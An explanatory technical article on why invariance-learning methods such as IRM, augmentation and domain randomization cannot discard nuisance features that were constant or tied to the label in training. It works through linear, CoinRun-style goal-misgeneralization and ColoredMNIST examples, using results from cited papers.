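# Why invariance learning cannot remove nuisance features that never varied during training

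## What does invariance learning remove, and what does it mean for a feature never to vary?

Invariance learning is a family of machine learning techniques that train a model to ignore properties of its input that are irrelevant to its task. For example, a model that recognizes animals in photographs should give the same answer whether a cow stands in a field or on a beach. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it adjusts the model to reduce error on the training data, and any property that predicts the right answer in those data helps, even an irrelevant one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network can do well on these pictures by distinguishing green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

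Invariance methods aim to prevent this kind of failure. They all rely on some property of the input changing while the correct answer stays the same, and they train the model to disregard that change. They have difficulty with properties that never change in this way during training.

### Features, environments and support

Suppose a robot must find a cup on a table. A neural network takes a camera image and outputs the cup's position or movements of the robot's arm. A feature is any property of the image that the network could use, such as the cup's shape, the table's colour or height, or the direction of the light. The network's inner layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the last layer computes the output from it.

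The shape of the cup matters to the task. The lighting and the table's colour and height are nuisance features, meaning they should not affect the model's output or the agent's goal. A nuisance feature that predicts the right answer in training but may stop doing so later is called a spurious correlate. For example, if a lamp usually stands over the cup in training, brightness is a spurious correlate of the cup's position.

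Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the task. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, gave random textures to every object in their simulated scenes because their detector had to find objects by size and shape. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) describes tasks in which the robot had to tell objects apart by colour, and for these the researchers did not randomize the object textures. Table height is a nuisance for identifying the goal but not for choosing the movement, because the cup remains the goal at any height while the arm has to move differently to reach it.

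An environment is a source of training data, or a setting of a simulator, whose distribution can differ from those of other environments. Kitchen photographs and office photographs would be two environments for the cup robot. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with nonzero probability. If every training image shows a white table, images of black tables lie outside the training support.

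### Where each method gets its variation

One way of teaching invariance is to compare environments. The developer keeps the data from each source apart and adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, write the general form as

$$\min_f \sum_{e} \lambda_e R^e(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}\left(\{S_e(f)\}\right)$$

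Here $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss, or risk, of the model $f$ in environment $e$, $\lambda_e$ is the weight of that environment, and $S_e(f)$ is some statistic of the model there. The penalty measures how far the model is from having the same relation to the label in every environment, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the objective that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, is a widely studied member of this group. In words, it looks for a representation on top of which one and the same final classifier is the best possible classifier in every training environment. As a formula:

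$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

$\Phi$ is the representation and $w$ is the classifier that acts on it. Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictions. The constraint allows only representations for which the same classifier is best in both the kitchen and the office. For common loss functions, this means that the expected label must be the same in both environments for each value of the representation that lies in the support of both.

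This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

$\Phi$ is now the whole predictor, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If scaling the predictor's output up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty is positive. Later variants use other statistics, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) mentions one that penalizes the variance of the risks across environments.

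A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates the constraint. The target $Y$ equals a cause $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An effect of the target, $X_2$, equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The first environment has $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the second has $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression on both variables gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and about 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Because the weights differ, no single classifier on top of both variables is optimal in both environments. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in each environment, which is the solution IRM is meant to find.

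The variation therefore comes from differences between sources of data. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, comparing the countries shows that the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. Two random subsets of one large dataset would not reveal this, because both follow the same distribution. For the same reason, Arjovsky and colleagues object to the common practice of shuffling data from different sources together, which destroys the information about what changed between them.

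Augmentation needs no separate environments, because the developer creates the variation by altering training inputs and keeping their labels. Cropping, mirroring or shifting the colours of one picture of a cup, for example, turns it into many. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained a standard image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that random cropping and resizing raised its accuracy from 63.5% to about 70%. The developer has to choose alterations that preserve the label, which *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) defines as those equivalent to a change in the spurious factors alone. That paper's exact guarantee of invariance requires all possible label-preserving alterations, far more than any developer applies. With fewer alterations, according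 to *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019), the model becomes robust to the specific forms of variation present in training.

Networks can also learn invariance from unaltered data, which Bouchacourt and colleagues found to be its main source. They measured how much transforming an image changed a network's representation, before and after training. Training made the networks more invariant to shifts in position and to changes of appearance such as brightness, which matched the ways ImageNet images of the same class differ from each other. It made them less invariant to rotation and shear, which did not seem to account for those differences. The experiments covered two network designs on one dataset, so the pattern may not hold in general.

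Domain randomization applies the same idea in simulation. The developer trains the robot's model in a simulator with randomly drawn settings, so the model has to work across all of them. Tobin and colleagues randomized the textures of the table, floor and robot, the number and position of the lights, the camera's position and angle, and the number and shape of irrelevant objects on the table. Their detectors then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, although the training images all came from the simulator. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) models each image as depending on a relevant property, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant one, such as its texture. Training encourages the network to disregard the irrelevant property if the label is independent of it. Drawing the texture at random, without regard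 to the label, makes the two independent.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, state the aim in terms of support:

$$\text{supp}(p_{\text{real}}) \subseteq \text{supp}(p_{\text{DR}})$$

The randomized simulator need not match how often each kind of scene occurs in reality, but it should be able to produce every real scene. One task, placing an empty cup, is close to the running example. After training in an unvaried simulator, the real robot succeeded in 5.4% of trials. Random lighting alone raised this to 8.6%, random background textures to 10.2% and random table height to 24.8%. Randomizing all three, along with the camera position and the irrelevant objects, raised it to 41.0%. The large gain from table height is weaker evidence about invariance than its size suggests, because varying the height also gives the arm practice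 in reaching to different levels.

In domain randomization, the designers list the features that will vary. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the simulator on which Jin and colleagues built their study, randomizes five things: clutter, lighting, background, table height and the wording of instructions. To avoid confusing the model, it excludes from the clutter any object that resembles the one the robot needs. A robot trained there to find a cup would not have had to distinguish it from similar vessels.

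### Constant features, tied features and stable correlates

To say that a feature "never varied" can mean three different things, and they call for different remedies.

A constant feature takes a single value throughout training. For example, the table might be white in every image or always have the same height. Developers sometimes keep a feature constant deliberately. Tobin and colleagues randomized almost everything else in the scene but fixed the height of the table, because they had to estimate positions from a single uncalibrated camera and a fixed height reduced the problem to two dimensions.

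A tied feature does change, but only together with the label or goal. Suppose the lamp in the simulator always lights the half of the table where the cup stands. The light then moves from image to image, and a log of the simulator's settings would show plenty of variety. But no image shows the cup in one half and the light in the other, so "find the cup" and "find the light" work equally well throughout training.

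A stable correlate is a feature whose correlation with the label is imperfect but the same in every training environment. Suppose the lamp lights the cup's half of the table in 90% of images, in both the kitchen and the office, and the cup is sometimes hard to make out, so the lamp is a useful hint. The rule "the cup is in the lit half" is then wrong 10% of the time in both places, so the variance of the risks is zero. The best classifier on top of the lamp's position is the same in both environments, so the lamp's position satisfies the IRM constraint too. In the regression example, we would make the same change by setting $\sigma^2 = 10$ in both environments. The weights, previously 0.09 and 0.91, would then be equal, and the constraint would allow $X_2$.

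Chen, Xiong and colleagues prove a general version of this for data split into groups. If something in the spurious features predicts the label in the same way in every group, the optimal solution of the invariance objective uses it and fails once the correlation shifts. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that the invariant part can be unidentifiable, even with unlimited data, when environments do not differ in how they shift the spurious features.

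The lamp is a stable correlate, but it lights the wrong half in 100 of every 1,000 images. These images are counterexamples to the rule "find the light". Cross-environment penalties cannot use them, because the penalties respond only to differences between environments and the counterexamples are equally common in both. The ordinary error term counts them, but only in proportion to their number. Reweighting methods can give them more influence. If the developer gives each counterexample nine times the weight of an ordinary image, the two kinds balance (900 against 100 × 9) and the position of the lamp no longer predicts anything. Alternatively, the developer can split the dataset into a majority group that follows the correlation and a minority group that breaks it, and treat the groups as environments. The correlation then differs between them, so a penalty can act on it.

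Both remedies require some prior knowledge of the spurious correlation, or a model that already relies on it, to pick out the counterexamples. They can also miss a spurious feature. Chen, Xiong and colleagues construct a case with two spurious features of different strength, in which splitting the data into majority and minority groups exposes the stronger one, but the resulting classifier still depends on the weaker. A constant or tied feature leaves no counterexamples to find. If the lamp lights the cup's half in all 1,000 images, there is no counterexample to give a larger weight, and no way of dividing the images produces a group in which the lamp lights the half without the cup.

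### From features to goals

The same distinctions apply to reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards for what they do. The intended goal is what the designer meant the reward to teach, here "reach the cup". A proxy goal is a different goal that earns similar reward in training, such as "reach the brightest spot on the table". Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations and distinguished goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability. A robot that gets stuck or knocks the cup over has failed in capability, while one that steers round every obstacle to an empty, well-lit corner has the wrong goal.

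A proxy goal of this kind often relies on a tied feature. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far right of the training levels. The levels varied in many other respects, but Langosco and colleagues conclude that such diversity is not enough without "diversity of a different sort". The training set lacked distinguishing levels, in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour, so both goals fit the training data equally well. Which goal the agent learns then depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution among those that fit equally well. That bias may not favour the goal the designer intended.

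A model can therefore ignore an unvaried feature by luck, or because its design happens to favour the right solution. The claim examined here is that designers can rely on an invariance method to discard a nuisance feature only if training or augmentation separates that feature from the target. To separate them, training has to include cases where the usual link between the nuisance and the target does not hold, in a form the method can use. A penalty needs a correlation that differs between environments, reweighting needs counterexamples, and augmentation and domain randomization need independent random changes to the nuisance. Such separation is necessary but may not be sufficient for the method to discard the feature.

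## Why can the training objective not detect a feature that never varied?

Training adjusts a model to improve a score that depends only on how the model behaves on the training data. If a nuisance feature never varies independently of the target in those data, a model that relies on the feature and a model that ignores it can behave identically there and so receive the same score.

### The argument

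The reasoning has four steps:

1. Every loss and every invariance penalty depends only on what the model does with the training inputs and their augmented versions.
2. Two models that do the same thing with all of those inputs therefore get the same loss and the same penalty.
3. If a nuisance feature is constant or tied, a model that ignores it and a model that uses it can do the same thing with all of those inputs.
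4. The objective therefore cannot rank the model that ignores the feature above the model that uses it.

This applies to both the variance penalty and the IRM penalty, because the developer computes them from the model's outputs and the labels alone. Some methods use the inner representation instead of the output, so this applies to them only if the two models also match in their inner layers.

Such a matching pair is easy to construct. Suppose a network $f$ receives the relevant features $x_1$ and a nuisance feature $x_2$, and $x_2$ equals $c$ throughout training. A second network $g$ overwrites $x_2$ with $c$ and then proceeds exactly as $f$ does:

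$$g(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1, c)$$

By construction, $g$ ignores $x_2$, but its inner values and output match those of $f$ on every training input. If the relevant features determine $x_2$ in training, so that $x_2 = t(x_1)$, then $g(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1, t(x_1))$ has the same two properties.

More data from the same sources would not help, because $x_2 = c$ in those samples too. A better optimizer would not help either, since the two networks score equally well and a perfect optimizer could return either one. In their analysis of IRM, Rosenfeld and colleagues assume infinite samples from each environment to separate flaws in the objective from the effects of limited data.

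The argument shows only that the objective has the same value for both networks, not that training will produce the one that uses $x_2$. It also covers only terms that depend on behaviour at the training inputs. A penalty on the size of the weights is an exception because it depends on the model's parameters, as discussed under regularization below. A penalty on how sharply the output would respond to a small change in $x_2$ is also an exception. But to target $x_2$, the developer would have to know that it is a nuisance, and the penalty would then work much like a small artificial variation of $x_2$.

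### A constant feature

Suppose the target is $y = 2x_1 + 3$ and the nuisance feature $x_2$ equals 1 throughout training. The model is linear:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

Because $x_2$ is always 1, the model's prediction in training is $w_1 x_1 + (w_2 + b)$. Every model with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 + b = 3$ fits the data perfectly. The data determine the sum of $w_2$ and $b$ but not their individual values.

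Suppose three of these models have $w_2$ equal to 0, 1.5 and 3, and $b$ equal to 3, 1.5 and 0. If $x_2$ becomes 2 in deployment, each model predicts $2x_1 + 2w_2 + b = 2x_1 + 3 + w_2$, so the errors are 0, 1.5 and 3. Only the model with $w_2 = 0$ ignores the nuisance, but all three make the same predictions on the training data, so their training errors cannot distinguish it from the other two.

Comparing environments does not change this. Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 in the kitchen data and between 5 and 10 in the office data, while $x_2$ is 1 in both. The environments differ a great deal, but all three models have zero error in both, so the variance of the risks is zero. The IRM penalty is also zero, because scaling a perfect prediction up or down cannot reduce its error. The original IRM constraint holds too, since a classifier with zero error in both environments is optimal in both.

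Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove more generally that if a model's total training loss is at most $\delta$, its IRM penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change with the dummy multiplier. A model with zero loss therefore has zero penalty, whichever features it uses. They conclude that the penalty gives little protection when the training environments are so similar that spurious features alone can produce a low loss.

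The three models would also tie if the data were noisy, because they make the same predictions on the training data. Random noise in $y$ would give each model the same error, and if the kitchen data were noisier than the office data, each would have the same positive variance penalty.

A single example with a different value of $x_2$ lets the loss distinguish the three models. In the noise-free case, suppose we add an input with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$ and $y = 5$. The models predict 5, 6.5 and 8, with squared errors of 0, 2.25 and 9. Only the model with $w_2 = 0$ now fits all the data, so the ordinary loss selects it without an invariance penalty. An augmentation that changes $x_1$ but leaves $x_2$ at 1 would not distinguish the models, however many inputs it added.

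A related gap appears when a feature varies in training but only over a limited range. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that exploits it. They draw a ball around the average value of the nuisance features in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's data. Inside the balls the classifier uses only the invariant features. Outside them it behaves like an ordinary classifier that uses everything. The share of training inputs on which it departs from the ideal invariant classifier is at most

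$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

where $d_e$ is the number of nuisance features and $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 nuisance features and $\epsilon = 2$, this comes to fewer than 4 inputs in a million. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so the classifier looks almost perfectly invariant in training. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly all inputs fall outside the balls. If the nuisance correlations are also reversed there strongly enough, the classifier is wrong on about 97.5% of inputs or more. The theorem establishes that such a classifier exists. Whether ordinary training would find one is a separate matter, but the objective gives very little reason to avoid it.

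### A tied feature

A simplified version of the CoinRun game shows the same problem for a feature that does change. A level is a line, with a coin at position $c$ and the end of the level at position $e$. The agent heads for a weighted average of the two:

$$h = \alpha c + (1-\alpha) e$$

The designer wants $\alpha = 1$, which sends the agent to the coin. In training, the coin always lies at the end of the level, so $c = e$ whether the level is 5, 8 or 12 units long, and $h = c$ for every value of $\alpha$. The derivative of the squared-error loss with respect to $\alpha$ is $2(h - c)(c - e)$. Because $c - e$ is zero in every level, gradient descent never moves $\alpha$ from its starting value.

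If the coin is now at 3 and the level ends at 10, an agent with $\alpha = 1$ goes to 3 and gets the coin. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it goes to 6.5 and misses the coin by 3.5 units, and with $\alpha = 0$ it runs to the end at 10 and misses by 7. All three agents had identical training records.

Varying the length of the levels or mirroring them would not have prevented this, because the coin and the end move together. Sorting the levels into environments by length leaves $c = e$ in every group. If training had included the level with the coin at 3, its squared error would have been $49(1-\alpha)^2$, which is zero only for $\alpha = 1$.

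Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the argument for reinforcement learning in general. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi; \theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi; \theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $\theta$ is the level, and $V^{R}$ and $V^{\tilde{R}}$ are the expected returns under the intended goal and the proxy goal, respectively. They note that non-distinguishing levels "never offer a training signal against optimally pursuing the proxy goal". The two goals can differ under this definition, as long as any policy that maximizes expected return under the proxy also maximizes it under the intended goal.

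Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem covers training sets in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels are distinguishing (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the weight above). An optimizer that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return can produce a proxy-seeking policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. If training contains no distinguishing levels, $\alpha = 0$, so the condition holds even for a perfect optimizer, with $\varepsilon = 0$. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, distinguishing levels make up 90% of deployment, and following the proxy on those levels can lower the return by more than 0.5. Under the theorem, a policy with a perfect training score can then fall short of the best possible return in deployment by more than 0.45 on average. Like the linear examples, the theorem shows what the objective permits, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive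 bias.

To remedy this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. This also depends on variation. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly has no shortfall in any non-distinguishing level, so a search through such levels would find nothing to correct. The researchers therefore assume that the developer can train in distinguishing levels once a search has identified them, and that the reward there reliably favours the intended goal.

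Varying other features did not prevent the problem in CoinRun, and it can even contribute to it. Langosco and colleagues list variety in training among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, along with a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training. Without enough variety, agents tend to memorize action sequences that fail in any new setting. Training on levels that vary in every respect except that the coin is always at the end can therefore produce an agent skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal in new levels.

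### Does regularization remove the feature anyway?

One objection is that developers usually combine the loss with regularization, which favours simpler models. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights a little at every step, so a weight that does nothing useful should shrink toward zero. Gradient descent from small starting values has a similar tendency even without weight decay. Since the constant term $b$ can do everything that $w_2$ does in the first example, one might expect training to drive $w_2$ to zero.

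The outcome depends on how the developer sets up the model. The table shows what happens to the constant-feature example under different choices.

| Training setup | $w_2$ | $b$ | Size of error when $x_2$ becomes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero, trained constant term | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Penalty on $w_2$ but not on $b$ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No constant term in the model | 3 | none | 3 |
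| $x_2$ centred at zero, no weight decay | initial value | 3 | size of the initial value |
| $x_2$ centred at zero, weight decay on $w_2$ only | shrinks to 0 | 3 | shrinks to 0 |

In the first row, the gradient for $w_2$ is the average error times $x_2$, and the gradient for $b$ is the average error times 1. Since $x_2 = 1$, the two gradients are equal at every step. Both parameters start at zero and rise together until they add up to 3, so half of the constant ends up in the nuisance feature's weight. This is also the solution with the smallest sum of squares, so a very light penalty on both parameters gives nearly the same result.

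Centring subtracts the training average from the feature, so $x_2$ becomes 0 in training. Its weight $w_2$ then has no effect on any training prediction and receives no gradient. Without weight decay, if $w_2$ starts at 0.4, it stays at 0.4, and the error in deployment is 0.4. Weight decay will shrink $w_2$, because no gradient from the training loss counteracts the decay.

The error in deployment can depend on the unit of measurement, even though changing the unit adds no information to the data or the objective. Suppose $x_2$ is the height of a table, 1 metre throughout training and 2 metres in deployment. With heights in metres, gradient descent from zero gives the deployment error of 1.5 listed in the table. With heights in centimetres, the training input is 100 instead of 1, so the gradient for $w_2$ is 100 times the gradient for $b$. The $w_2 x_2$ term then fits nearly all of the constant,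 and the deployment error is about 3.

Regularization helps even less with the tied feature. Write the agent's destination as $uc + ve$, where $c$ and $e$ are the positions of the coin and the end of the level. Every pair of weights with $u + v = 1$ fits the training data. Gradient descent from zero gives $u = v = 0.5$, so when the coin is at 3 and the end is at 10, the agent goes to 6.5 and reaches neither. If the input happens to encode the end of the level on a scale three times as large, the end gets 90% of the influence and the agent goes to 9.3. A penalty on the size of the weights does not depend on which feature is the coin.

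In real networks, training can remove the weights on a feature that never varied, but this depends on the setup. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits where some pixels near the border are always black, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Black has the value 0, so the weights on these pixels never affect a training prediction. Standard training with regularization drives these weights towards zero. Without regularization they keep their initial values, which usually does little harm because those values are small. When Izmailov and colleagues started from larger values, most kinds of image corruption did more damage.

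They also trained Bayesian networks, which average the predictions of many weight settings that are plausible given the data. The data do not constrain the weights of the always-black pixels, so these weights are random draws from the distribution assumed before training. When random noise lit up these pixels at test time, the Bayesian network classified 43.2% of the digits correctly, against 70.6% for the standard network. On clean images the two were almost equal, at 98.2% and 98.5%. The noise affected the whole image, so the border pixels may not account for the entire gap.

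Izmailov and colleagues extend the result to any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in training, and describe standard training as robust to changes in it. The linear example suggests that this robustness does not always hold. If the regularizer penalizes weights and constant terms equally, their proposition gives $w_2 = b$ when $x_2$ is always 1, which is the solution with an error of 1.5. The regularizer does shrink the feature's weight to zero if the feature is always zero, as with black pixels.

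*Near-Zero Token Embeddings* offers a more recent case from language models.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) examines OLMoE, an open language model. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a list of numbers called an embedding for each one. If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding gets a gradient of exactly zero, so only weight decay acts on it. In a set of 251 embeddings, 250 had shrunk to a length of about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ by the end of training. But if a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, those of absent tokens keep a length of about 1. This is because the output layer compares all the tokens in the vocabulary at each step, so even absent tokens receive gradients. Whether an unused embedding disappears therefore depends on a design choice unrelated to invariance.

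Some methods put a preference for simplicity into the objective. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) shows that ordinary training and IRM can both fail on classification tasks in which the invariant features contain all the information about the label. Adding an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation carries, overcomes many of these failures. The bottleneck could discourage a model from using a noisy spurious feature, because the noise adds information to the representation. But it cannot distinguish the networks $f$ and $g$ described above, because their representations are identical on every training input and so carry the same amount of information.

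Regularization can therefore remove an unvaried feature, and a developer who knows that an input is constant can set up the regularization to do so. Without such planning, whether the feature is removed depends on how the model happens to be parametrized. The invariance objective does not contribute to the removal.

### Underspecification

The general problem is called underspecification in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may still behave very differently in deployment. In the constant-feature example, they include all models with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 + b = 3$.

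The definition refers to held-out data because developers normally check a model on examples they did not train it on. If they pick those examples at random from the same dataset, $x_2$ is 1 there too, and the coin is still at the end of the level. The check confirms that the model has not just memorized its training examples, but it cannot reveal which features the model uses.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology with the same structure as $w_2 + b = 3$. A simple epidemic model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with an infectious period of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a period of 10 days. They fitted the model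 by gradient descent and found that the starting value of $D$ determined which pair of values they got. Two of their fits matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

Their genetic example resembles a tied feature. Many genetic variants occur together so often that it is hard to tell which of them influences a trait, so researchers often group the variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large health database, to build 1,000 models of eye pressure with different representatives. The models performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so the British results were little help in choosing a model. This example fits the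 argument less closely than the epidemic model does, because the variants are not perfectly tied and the populations may differ in other ways.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong feature. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information missing from the image, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse in training. Ignoring a stable correlate, such as the lamp that usually lights the cup's half of the table, can also reduce training accuracy. A model loses no accuracy by ignoring a constant or tied feature, so such a model can already be among the best-scoring ones, but the training data provide no grounds for selecting it.

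## How much must environments differ before a spurious feature can be identified?

Unlike a constant or tied feature, a stable correlate sometimes does not match the label. An invariance method can therefore detect it if the rate of mismatch differs between environments. The required difference depends on the number of spurious features, the amount of data and the method.

### A stable correlate and an unstable one

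Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a spurious feature takes the same two values and matches the label 90% of the time in both training environments. The best classifier that uses only this feature gives the matching label log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. This classifier is best in both environments, so the feature passes the IRM test. If the feature instead matches the label only 70% of the time in the second environment, the best log-odds for that environment are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. No single classifier is then best in both environments, so the feature fails the test.

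The strength of the penalty depends on the size of the difference. If a classifier gives the matching label log-odds of $s$, the gradient that IRM penalizes in environment $e$ is

$$s\,(\sigma(s) - p_e)$$

where $p_e$ is the match rate and $\sigma(s)$ is the probability that corresponds to log-odds of $s$. With match rates of 90% in both environments, $s = 2.20$ makes both gradients zero. With rates of 90% and 70%, ordinary training settles on 80%, or $s = 1.39$, and the squared gradient is 0.019 in each environment. With rates of 90% and 89%, it is only about 0.0001. A small difference is also harder to tell from chance. The gap between 90% and 70% reaches two standard errors with about 30 examples per environment, but the gap between 90% and 89% takes about 7,500.

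In ColoredMNIST, a common test problem for IRM, the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, while its colour matches 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and work out the solutions exactly. Ordinary training produces a predictor whose output always matches the colour, while IRM produces one that uses only the shape. In a test environment where colour matches the label 10% of the time, the ordinary predictor is wrong on 90% of inputs and the IRM predictor on 25%.

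If colour matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments, the constraint would also allow a predictor that uses both bits. IRM would return that predictor because it has the lower risk. Its prediction would match the colour whenever the two bits differed, and it would be wrong on 90% of the test inputs.

IRM can fail even when the environments differ. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In a test environment where the colour correlation is reversed, the exact form of IRM has a loss of 0.18 and ordinary training has a loss of 0.28. The linear form, on which the practical gradient penalty is based, has a loss of 0.38. The gradient condition checks only whether rescaling the whole output would reduce the error, and a predictor can pass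 this check while using colour. In this example, even infinitely many training environments would not fix the problem.

### The size and direction of the difference

Zhou and colleagues analyse the general problem for linear models with Gaussian noise. The input has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant and $d-k$ are spurious. The label $Y$ is a linear function of the invariant part plus noise, and the spurious part in environment $e$ is

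$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)} Y + \eta$$

The vector $\mu^{(e)}$ specifies how strongly each spurious feature follows the label, and $\eta$ is random noise. Only $\mu^{(e)}$ changes between environments. If it is the same in every environment, so is the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Every $k$-dimensional subspace then passes the invariance test, so comparing environments cannot identify the invariant subspace at any sample size.

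The separation parameter $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ. For inputs with the same invariant part, we compare the average of each spurious feature across environments and take the largest gap. The root mean square of this gap over all inputs is $\gamma$. Under further regularity assumptions, the number of samples needed from each environment is proportional to

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

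where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the requirement. Doubling the number of environments without changing $\gamma$ halves the requirement per environment, but the total number of samples stays the same. Many similar environments therefore help no more than extra data from a few of them would.

A large $\gamma$ is not enough if the environments all differ in the same direction. Suppose there are two spurious features and three environments, with $\mu$ equal to (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The first feature varies a lot, so $\gamma$ is large, but the environments reveal nothing about the second. If the vectors were (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), the largest gap would be smaller but both features would vary. To capture this, Zhou and colleagues combine the differences between environments in a matrix:

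$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')})(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')})^\top$$

The rank of $\mathcal{F}$ is the number of independent directions in which the environments differ. It is 1 in the first example and 2 in the second. If the rank equals the number of spurious dimensions, the invariance test identifies the invariant subspace, apart from exceptional parameter values where effects cancel exactly. Reaching this rank takes at least $d-k+1$ environments. The sample-size formula also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ is at least proportional to $\gamma^2$, which rules out spurious directions that barely vary across environments.

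### How many environments does IRM need?

Rosenfeld and colleagues find a similar threshold for IRM in a linear classification model. The invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the means of the $d_e$ environmental features change between environments. With more than $d_e$ training environments, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor except in degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer, if the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, the best solution that IRM allows uses environmental features.

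The threshold exists because a combination of features can stay stable across environments even when each feature varies. Suppose there are two environmental features, each with noise of variance 1. When the label is +1, their averages are 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. The signs reverse when the label is −1. Each feature's relation to the label changes by a factor of three, but their sum averages 4 in both environments when the label is +1, and −4 when it is −1. Because the sum's relation to the label is stable, IRM allows a classifier based on it.

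Such a classifier is also right on 99.8% of training inputs, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses an invariant feature with an average of 1 and the same noise. If the averages become −3 and −1 in deployment, the classifier based on the sum is right on only 0.2% of inputs. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 5 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its average there would be 7.

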